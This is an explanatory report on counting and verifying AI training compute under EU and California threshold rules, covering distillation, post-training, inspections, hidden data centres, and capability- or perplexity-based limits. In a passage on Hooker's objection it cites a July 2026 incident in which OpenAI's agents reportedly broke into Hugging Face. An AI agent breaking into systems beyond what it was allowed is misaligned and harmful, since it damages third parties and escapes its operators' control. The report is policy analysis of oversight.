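Developers can merge models by combining their parameters, and the European Commission counts the training of all the models that went into the result. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a base model, makes two versions of it with another 5 × 10²³ FLOP each, and merges the two versions. The total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the officer counts the base once and 1.7 × 10²⁵ if it is counted with each version. Erben and colleagues would count it once. The Commission does not address the point, but counting the base once is the natural reading because the developer performed those operations only once.

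Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about how to count compute when a developer combines existing models as experts inside a larger one. If ten models took 10²⁵ FLOP each, the Commission's rule gives 10²⁶ for the combination. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10²⁵, because combining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining models, and that regulators might then have to add up the compute of all ten.

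In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, its parent. The Commission explicitly excludes the parent's training, but the officer must still count the forward passes in which the parent generated private training data. If the parent's training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generating the data took 10²⁴ and the small model's own training took 3 × 10²⁴, the small model's total is 4 × 10²⁴. Including the parent's training would make it 5.4 × 10²⁵. Few decisions about counting can change a total so much, yet SB 53 doesn't specify whether to include the parent's training.

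### Changes after the main run

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including changes after release, as work on the same model. Updates alone can therefore push a model over the threshold a year after its release.

The rule is less clear when a developer builds several versions from one base model, because the guidelines support two ways of counting. Suppose that a developer spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a base model and then 10²⁴ on each of ten specialised versions. Under the Commission's definition, these may all be one model with a total of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But training a medical version, for example, contributes nothing to the capabilities of a programming version. An officer who counts only the compute that contributed to each version will report ten totals of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all below the threshold.

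Another company that modifies the model counts its own compute and compares it with the one-third rule, which is only indicative. The Commission chose a fraction because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the entire threshold for systemic risk. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that knows how much compute Meta used can therefore use almost four times as much compute to modify Llama before it becomes a provider as a company that cannot estimate the figure.

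The Commission does not explain whether to count modifications by different companies together. If three companies in succession each used a quarter of the original compute, none would pass the one-third threshold, although the final model would have been trained with 75 per cent more compute than the original.

California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 has no separate figure for fine-tuning. Its count includes the original run, so even a lightly modified copy of a frontier model might be above the threshold. But the Emerging Technology Observatory's text defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, which seems to exclude a small company that only made the modification.

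### A model just under the line

Training the model with 200 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens took an estimated 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4 per cent below the EU threshold. If that estimate is off by up to 30 per cent, the largest error the Commission accepts, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission tells providers to notify it if the estimated value meets the threshold, and otherwise to monitor their compute use closely. On that basis, the officer does not have to notify. But the Commission also expects notification when a provider can foresee that a model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, and the officer would struggle to argue that this is unlikely here. If the short formula undercounts this model by 6 per cent, as it does Llama, pre-training alone uses 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

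The officer then counts the FLOP for the rest of the work. Suppose the developer generated 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with a model of the same active size and used half of them in the 8 trillion. During reinforcement learning, the model generated 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trained it on 250 billion of them.

| What the officer counts | FLOP added | Running total |
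|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Adjusting parameters in reinforcement learning | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the attempts | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating the synthetic data | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.13 × 10²⁵ |

The three additions come to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put the model over the threshold. An officer who counted only operations that adjust parameters would get 9.9 × 10²⁴ and would not file a notification. The full total seems correct under the Commission's general rule.

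Erben and colleagues proposed that providers need not track smaller items in detail if these together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks. The additions here make up 15 per cent, so their proposal would have let this model stay below the threshold. The Commission has no such exemption, and its 30 per cent margin does not serve as one, because it allows for errors in the estimate but not for leaving out work that the officer knows about.

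An error of 30 per cent can change whether a model is over the threshold only if the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year passes through that range in a little over five months. Llama, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well outside it. A rough count is therefore enough for models far from the threshold, but an officer whose count is 9.6 × 10²⁴ needs a more precise one to know whether the company has the legal duties.

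Regulators could settle most of the other disagreements by choosing a rule. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a repeated calculation is part of training, but once the Commission has excluded it, two officers with the same records should get the same result. The Commission could settle how to treat branching versions, successive modifications and the cost of scoring with one sentence each. California has a regular occasion to do the same, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how simply and how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

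Post-training is the largest item still open, and a single sentence may not settle it for long, because developers keep changing their post-training methods. Its importance depends on its share of total training compute. If the share is 1 per cent, post-training can put a model over the threshold only when pre-training is already within 1 per cent of it. At the 20 per cent estimated for DeepSeek-R1, it can put any model with more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training over the threshold. If the share reached half, the same would be true of any model with more than 5 × 10²⁴.

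## Checking a declared figure from outside

The officer who counted 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP works for the developer. The Commission sees only the notification, and it would have received none if the officer had counted only the operations that adjust parameters. To catch such an undercount, whether accidental or deliberate, someone outside the company has to notice that a figure is too low or that a notification is missing. A regulator can demand records, while independent researchers have to work from public information. A foreign government can see only what the other side shows it and what its own intelligence services find.

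### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to cover the computational resources used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The energy figure provides another check on the declared FLOP count. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so it would use about 21,600 megawatt-hours in 90 days. If a company reported that much electricity but only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its chips would have run at less than 12 per cent of their peak speed. The usual range is 20 to 60 per cent, so the Commission would have good reason to question the figures. The check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter, because an estimate calculated from the FLOP count will always agree with it.

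Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to punish a provider simply for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the answers don't establish whether a provider has complied, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks.

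Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider may have to open up the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that it gives its own employees. The Commission may make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint independent experts, after looking at any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

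These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how much compute went into it. With access to the model, an evaluator can count its parameters exactly, which gives P in the short formula. But a finished model contains no reliable record of D, the number of tokens it processed in training, or of how many generated samples the developer discarded. For those, the Commission would need the company's own training logs, dataset records and chip-hour figures. If the company had falsified them consistently, the Commission might not detect the false total.

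The Commission also can't ask for the records of a training run it doesn't know about. An employee is probably the most likely person to reveal a missing notification, since many engineers work on a large run. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

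If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own records, which can be compared with the developer's. Ansari says cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Software can also use such data to guess whether a customer is training a model, and in published tests it identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when customers disguise their activity. A cloud company also can't see what a customer does at another, and if a developer owns its data centres, there are no cloud company records to compare with its own.

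*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An understated FLOP count may not count as such a statement. A company that understated its FLOP count to avoid the law's other duties would still be violating them, but $1 million is a small sum for a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations.

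### The AI Office's staff and its first questions

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ slightly. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). McNeil reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. But in late September the New York Times still reported only about 40 people in the safety unit (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), so it is unclear how many of the new staff had joined that unit.

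Forty people should be enough to check the arithmetic for a few dozen models if they have the records. But the office must also evaluate models, follow up on incidents and enforce the other rules for general-purpose models, and checking a declared FLOP count may not seem the most urgent task.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

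By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The questions focused on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A dispute over a declared compute figure might not become public for some time, because the implementing regulation protects business secrets in the Commission's files.

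The same newsletter summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about compute use.

### Estimates from public information

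Outsiders without access use the same two formulas as the officer, but they have to guess more of the inputs. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for models whose developers have not given a total. Rahman compares two of these estimates with two figures that developers reported themselves.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Source of the figure | Nearest legal threshold | True total that would put the model on the other side |
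|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek | 10²⁵ (EU) | About 3 times as high |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 10²⁵ (EU) | Less than half as high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta | 10²⁶ (California) | 2.6 times as high |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 10²⁶ (California) | 1.5 times as high |

The estimate for GPT-5 leaves the least room for error, because the model would exceed California's threshold if the true total were only about 50% higher.

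The range of an estimate depends mainly on what the developer has disclosed. Suppose that news reports and satellite images suggest that a company used between 10,000 and 20,000 H100s for 60 to 90 days. Nobody outside knows how efficiently the chips ran, so an analyst has to allow for anything from 20 to 60 per cent of their peak:

Lowest: 10,000 × 5,184,000 s × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s × 0.20 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

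Highest: 20,000 × 7,776,000 s × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s × 0.60 ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The highest figure is nine times the lowest. The analyst could say with some confidence that the model was below California's threshold and probably above the EU's, but little more. If the company published the number of parameters and tokens, the short formula would typically estimate pre-training compute to within several per cent.

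Developers who publish their models are the easiest to check. Anyone can download Llama and count its parameters, although they have to take Meta's word for the number of training tokens. When a developer keeps both numbers secret, outsiders have to estimate compute from the chips it used, which is several times less precise. Post-training adds more uncertainty, because outsiders rarely know how long it lasted or how many attempts the model generated.

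An estimate of this kind can give the Commission a reason to ask for a company's records, though it can't prove that the company has broken the law. The reason is stronger if the company has not notified the Commission of any model and the lowest plausible estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Repeating part of a declared run

If two states agreed to limit training, each would have to check figures from the other's government, which also controls the auditors, the police and perhaps the electricity company. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that Koopmanschap and Barten include among the ways to verify a declared training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between copies. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training on chips they trust and compare the result with the next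 saved copy. They have to allow for small differences, because chips don't always round the same sum in the same way.

Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the run. Suppose the record has 6,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one false interval is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, repeating those 60 intervals would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three days on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak. The largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow is also 10²⁴ FLOP.

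A developer can also understate its total without falsifying any intervals, by handing over an accurate record of pre-training and leaving out the later stages or an entire second run. Every interval that the inspectors repeat will then match the record. To find what is missing, they have to account for the rest of the time that the chips were running. Shavit proposed having the chips themselves occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters they held. Inspectors could later retrieve the snapshots, and the developer would have to show which training run each came from.

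Snapshots of the model parameters held on chips should expose a hidden training run if the inspectors check enough chips. They would help less with the hardest items in the officer's count, such as synthetic data generation. A model's parameters don't change while it generates data, so a snapshot would look the same as one from a chip answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to know where the text went afterwards.

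The method also requires the developer to let inspectors use its training data and copies of its model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Proposals are therefore designed to let inspectors confirm the result without seeing the data or the model, for example by doing the repeated training in a secure facility that both sides control. States would similarly worry about handing over records of weapon engagements.

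In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining six layers of verification, so that a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. Their methods include security features in the chips, separate devices that measure power use and network traffic, staff interviews, and whistleblower programmes. The separate devices could be particularly useful when neither side trusts the other's chips.

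Few of these tools exist in a form that a treaty could rely on. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviewed in April 2026, cryptographic proof of training and meters built into chips were among the least mature. H100 chips already have counters that track their operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and software on the chip can access them. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a meter that resists tampering. It would take about four more years for enough chips with the meter to come into use, so a treaty could not depend on it for at least five and a half years. Ansari thinks inspectors could accept equipment that can be tampered with if tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do.

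Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites that states have declared. They imagine a regime in which every advanced AI chip is in a monitored building with inspectors, cameras and devices that measure power and network traffic. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, they have the operator switch those chips off. Because inspectors monitor every chip individually, this approach stays workable as the threshold falls and a prohibited run needs fewer chips, but it becomes more expensive because more people have enough chips to break the agreement.

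This optimism depends heavily on the option of turning chips off. A state can verify that a chip has no power much more easily than what a running chip computes. But a government whose companies earn money from those chips will not readily agree to turn them off whenever the other side has doubts. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the methods are technically feasible, not how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was applying them properly.

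### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors can't repeat a run at a site they don't know about. If the threshold is ten times lower, a site a tenth of the size can complete a prohibited run in the same time, so inspectors have to find smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding the sites is the first part of the task to become unworkable.

Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large and visible sites, so governments could find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal which building it is in. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten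 think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit rules out very little. If all the chips were as fast as an H100 and somebody could run them together at 40 per cent of their peak, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, and no proposed ban has a higher threshold. The missing chips are much more likely to be spread among many owners, but sales figures alone can't confirm that.

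Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, that many chips would reach the EU's threshold in about a month and California's in about ten months. These sites are recognisable because fairly small buildings rarely have rows of large cooling towers. Smaller data centres can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. In the test behind the 10-megawatt figure, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

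Electricity records help somewhat, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency sites, some of them much larger than 10 megawatts. An investigator who found a constant load of that size would still have to identify what was using it.

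A government could make outside checks harder by hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Rahman estimates that hardware kept in units below any proposed registration threshold could reach 10²⁵ FLOP for about $31 million and 10²⁶ for about $3.8 billion. Rahman's recommended countermeasures include encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips and examining financial accounts.

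Tracking chips looks the most promising of these because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors followed each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search only for chips sold before tracking began, and the number of those grows every year that tracking is delayed.

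### Traces of capacity and traces of use

Chips and electricity limit how much training can have taken place at a site. Even at full speed, 10,000 H100s can perform only 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Inspectors who had counted the chips and made sure that nobody added more could therefore confirm, without seeing any code, that no one had trained a model there with 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

A weapon's software setting leaves no physical trace comparable to that of a large computation, so in this respect an outsider has a much better chance of checking a FLOP total than of checking whether a drone can attack on its own.

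The ceiling is less informative about a large company. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, less than 1 per cent of what it could do in a year. For the rest of the year it may use the chips to serve customers, run experiments or train other models, all of which involve the same additions and multiplications. According to Ansari, power use alone can't distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

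Even a perfect meter on every chip would give only the total for the site. Someone would still have to divide that total among the models, and the developer has the records of which jobs belonged to which model. For the model just under the EU threshold, the disputed amount is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly half a day's work for those 100,000 chips.

A treaty could partly avoid this problem by limiting what inspectors can count, as Miotti's and Aguirre's caps on cluster speed do. Inspectors could check such a cap from the number and type of chips, whatever the owner said they were for. But the cap would restrict owners who never train a model, including companies that need a large cluster to serve their customers.

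## Whether the number still tracks what the rule is about

Inspectors who check every chip and log can at best confirm that a developer's training compute figure is right. The developer may have reported it honestly, stayed below the threshold and still released a model with the abilities that worried lawmakers. Training compute is a measurable proxy for those abilities, and it is useful only while the two rise together.

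The clearest sign that compute thresholds no longer reliably track capability comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took much less than 10²⁶. The totals include post-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out. These models fall outside the definition of "frontier models" in California's law, which starts at 10²⁶.

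In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Claude Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, may be exceptions that used more. Developers usually keep such totals secret, so an upper bound for one company's models is about the best public figure for 2026. Earlier models also fell below regulatory thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold California adopted that year.

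Few outsiders expected this. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that training compute was growing fourfold a year. If it had kept growing at that rate from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, a leading model in March 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 13 times the ceiling McCandlish gave.

backslashN thinks this is bad news for treaties that depend on finding large clusters. A site close to the smallest that satellites reliably detect could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. Anyone who knew Anthropic's methods could train most of the year's Claude models there. The methods are secret, however, so the owner of such a site would now lack knowledge more than hardware.

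### How capable models end up below the line

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, for example by choosing better training data or changing the model's design. Epoch AI calls the result software efficiency. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 did better on standard tests than the original GPT-4 did in March 2023, with less than a sixth of the training compute. As a rough estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

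The comparison is crude. DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, so the true saving was larger. But it was also trained on text written by another DeepSeek model, so efficiency does not explain the whole saving. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research into training methods.

Distillation adds very little to the count. Suppose a developer has trained a small model with 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then has a large model with 200 billion active parameters write 10 billion tokens of worked answers, and trains the small model on them:

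Writing the answers: 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training on them: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

Together these steps raise the small model's total by 0.2 per cent. Even if the developer threw away nine answers out of ten, the increase would be less than 2 per cent, because the European Commission leaves the large model's own training out of the count. A small model rarely matches the large one at everything, but if it has learned the large model's skill at finding flaws in software, a regulator worried about cyberattacks will care about that skill and not about the tasks it does worse. *Beyond Training* adds that small, efficient models can run on consumer hardware, where rules aimed at cloud companies don't reach them.

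A developer can also leave the model as it is and spend more computation on each answer. Suppose that a model solves a hard programming task once in 50 attempts, and that a program can test whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With 200 billion active parameters and 20,000 tokens per attempt, all 100 attempts take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A single H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish them in a little over two hours. The system now usually succeeds where it used to fail, and its training compute has not changed.

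Repeated sampling helps less when the attempts all fail for the same reason, or when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. That hundredfold difference is illustrative rather than measured, but it would take a model from California's threshold to well below the EU's.

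### Inference and the threshold laws

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice. None of the three addressed inference. The paper does not cover American state laws, but California's has the same gap because it counts only the compute used in the original training run and in later modifications to the model.

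The law still covers models once they are in use. A provider whose model is over the EU threshold must assess the risks the model could pose across the EU, and the Commission can consider autonomy and the use of tools when it designates a model below the threshold. But no threshold law requires a company to tell anyone when it starts using a hundred times as much computation on each answer.

Lawmakers would struggle to write such a duty. A training run is one long job for one customer, whereas inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them from other programs. Monitoring these requests could reveal what people ask, a privacy problem that counting training operations does not raise. *Beyond Training* reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing inference and found that 15 could build on commercial technology already in production, but that none was adequate against a capable state running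 the models itself.

It is also unclear what the number should measure. A limit on total inference would mostly track popularity, because a harmless chatbot with a hundred million users performs far more operations than a model that a small group uses to attack a power company. A limit per answer would track danger more closely, but it would also catch a chemist who leaves a model working on a problem overnight.

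### Hooker's objection and the case for a filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued well before these figures appeared that compute thresholds were shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, she holds that the same amount of training compute can mean a different level of risk a few years later, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. The way people use a model can also give it capabilities that its training compute does not reflect. A legislature that fixes a figure therefore relies on a relationship between compute and risk that researchers are constantly changing.

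Heim and Koessler accept much of this, since they defend compute only as a first filter and rely on other methods to establish how dangerous a model is. The disagreement is over how much a filter can miss and still be useful.

Later evidence mostly supports Hooker on stability. Epoch AI combines models' test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster from April 2024 than before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, Anthropic was reaching the frontier with far less compute than outsiders assumed.

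Missing a dangerous model is a worse error for the filter than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model may get no closer study at all, while the harmless model's developer only has to do some extra paperwork. McCandlish argued that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left one serious case outside the rules, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That claim needs some caution because McCandlish works for a competitor, Anthropic, and acknowledges that it does not know other developers' training figures.

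Anthropic still favors compute thresholds. When it supported California's law, it described 10²⁶ as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would newly cover more of its own models than of most others'. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended the opposite change for the EU, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

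Lowering the threshold helps only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut lasts roughly two years. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore holds best in the EU, where the Commission can revise the threshold and can also designate a model below it. In California, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, so Hooker's objection largely applies. It applies fully to a ban, where the threshold is the whole rule and no closer review was planned.

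### Regulating the company

A lower compute threshold covers more developers. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but he expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley.

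That is close to an argument for regulating companies directly, based on their revenue or AI research spending. A company could not escape such a rule by training more efficiently, distilling a smaller model or using more compute for inference. The rule could cover everything the company builds, including models it never releases. Revenue would also be easy to check, as it is under California's law.

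A company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. Suppose a payroll software company with revenue of $600 million fine-tunes a small model to answer tax questions. A test based on revenue alone would cover that company but miss a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales. A test based on research spending would cover the laboratory, but accountants and lawyers would have to decide which spending is for AI, and in a large technology company their decision could be nearly as disputed as a FLOP count.

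California protects the payroll company by applying its revenue test only to developers that have also passed 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test therefore narrows the law and cannot make up for a compute threshold that is too high. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose models each took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would still fall outside the law. Anthropic's recommendation handles this better because it keeps a size test and lowers the compute threshold, although the problem of drift remains.

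None of this transfers easily to a treaty. A defence ministry has no revenue, and its spending on AI may be a state secret.

### Testing what the model can do

A rule could instead apply to any model that passes certain tests, such as planning a cyberattack without help. These tests would measure something much closer to what lawmakers fear, however the developer produced the ability. They would detect gains from efficient training, distillation and long reasoning, if they let the model reason for as long as real users do.

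That condition is hard to write into a rule. A model that solves a task once in 50 attempts scores 2 per cent if evaluators give it one attempt, and about 87 per cent if they give it 100 and a way of checking the answers. Scores also depend on which tools the model can use and how skilfully someone sets it up. A developer that wants a low score can set its model up badly, and an outsider would struggle to tell poor setup from a weak model. A FLOP count does not depend on anyone's effort in this way.

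Even careful measurement leaves a range. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of about 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal limit were 155, the best estimate would be below it, but much of the interval would be above it. The interval's width of about seven points is large enough to matter, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much stronger reasoning model o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's own version of the index.

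Tests also become obsolete. When every leading model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and a law that names it has to change. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this has happened to many benchmarks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

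Timing matters most for a ban. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, but evaluators can test the model only once it exists. By the time they find that it exceeds the permitted level, the developer already has the model's weights, and someone else may have stolen them.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something between a count of operations and a test of abilities. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. Developers should therefore compare how well their models predict. The usual measure is the loss:

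L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had given each a probability of 1/4.

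On OpenAI's test data, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki suggested common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

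On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a penalty for breaking the rule.

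Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would account for more efficient training. If a new method trains a better predictor with the same number of operations, perplexity falls while the FLOP count stays the same. But developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect any capability gained at that stage, and it doesn't fall when a finished model reasons at length.

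Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a limit on it could push developers to rely on that stage more heavily. Kaplan used OpenAI's models as evidence, scoring them on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

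| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its minimum capability but not its maximum. If that is right, a regulator could use a very low loss as a reason to examine a model, but not a higher loss as a reason to leave it unexamined.

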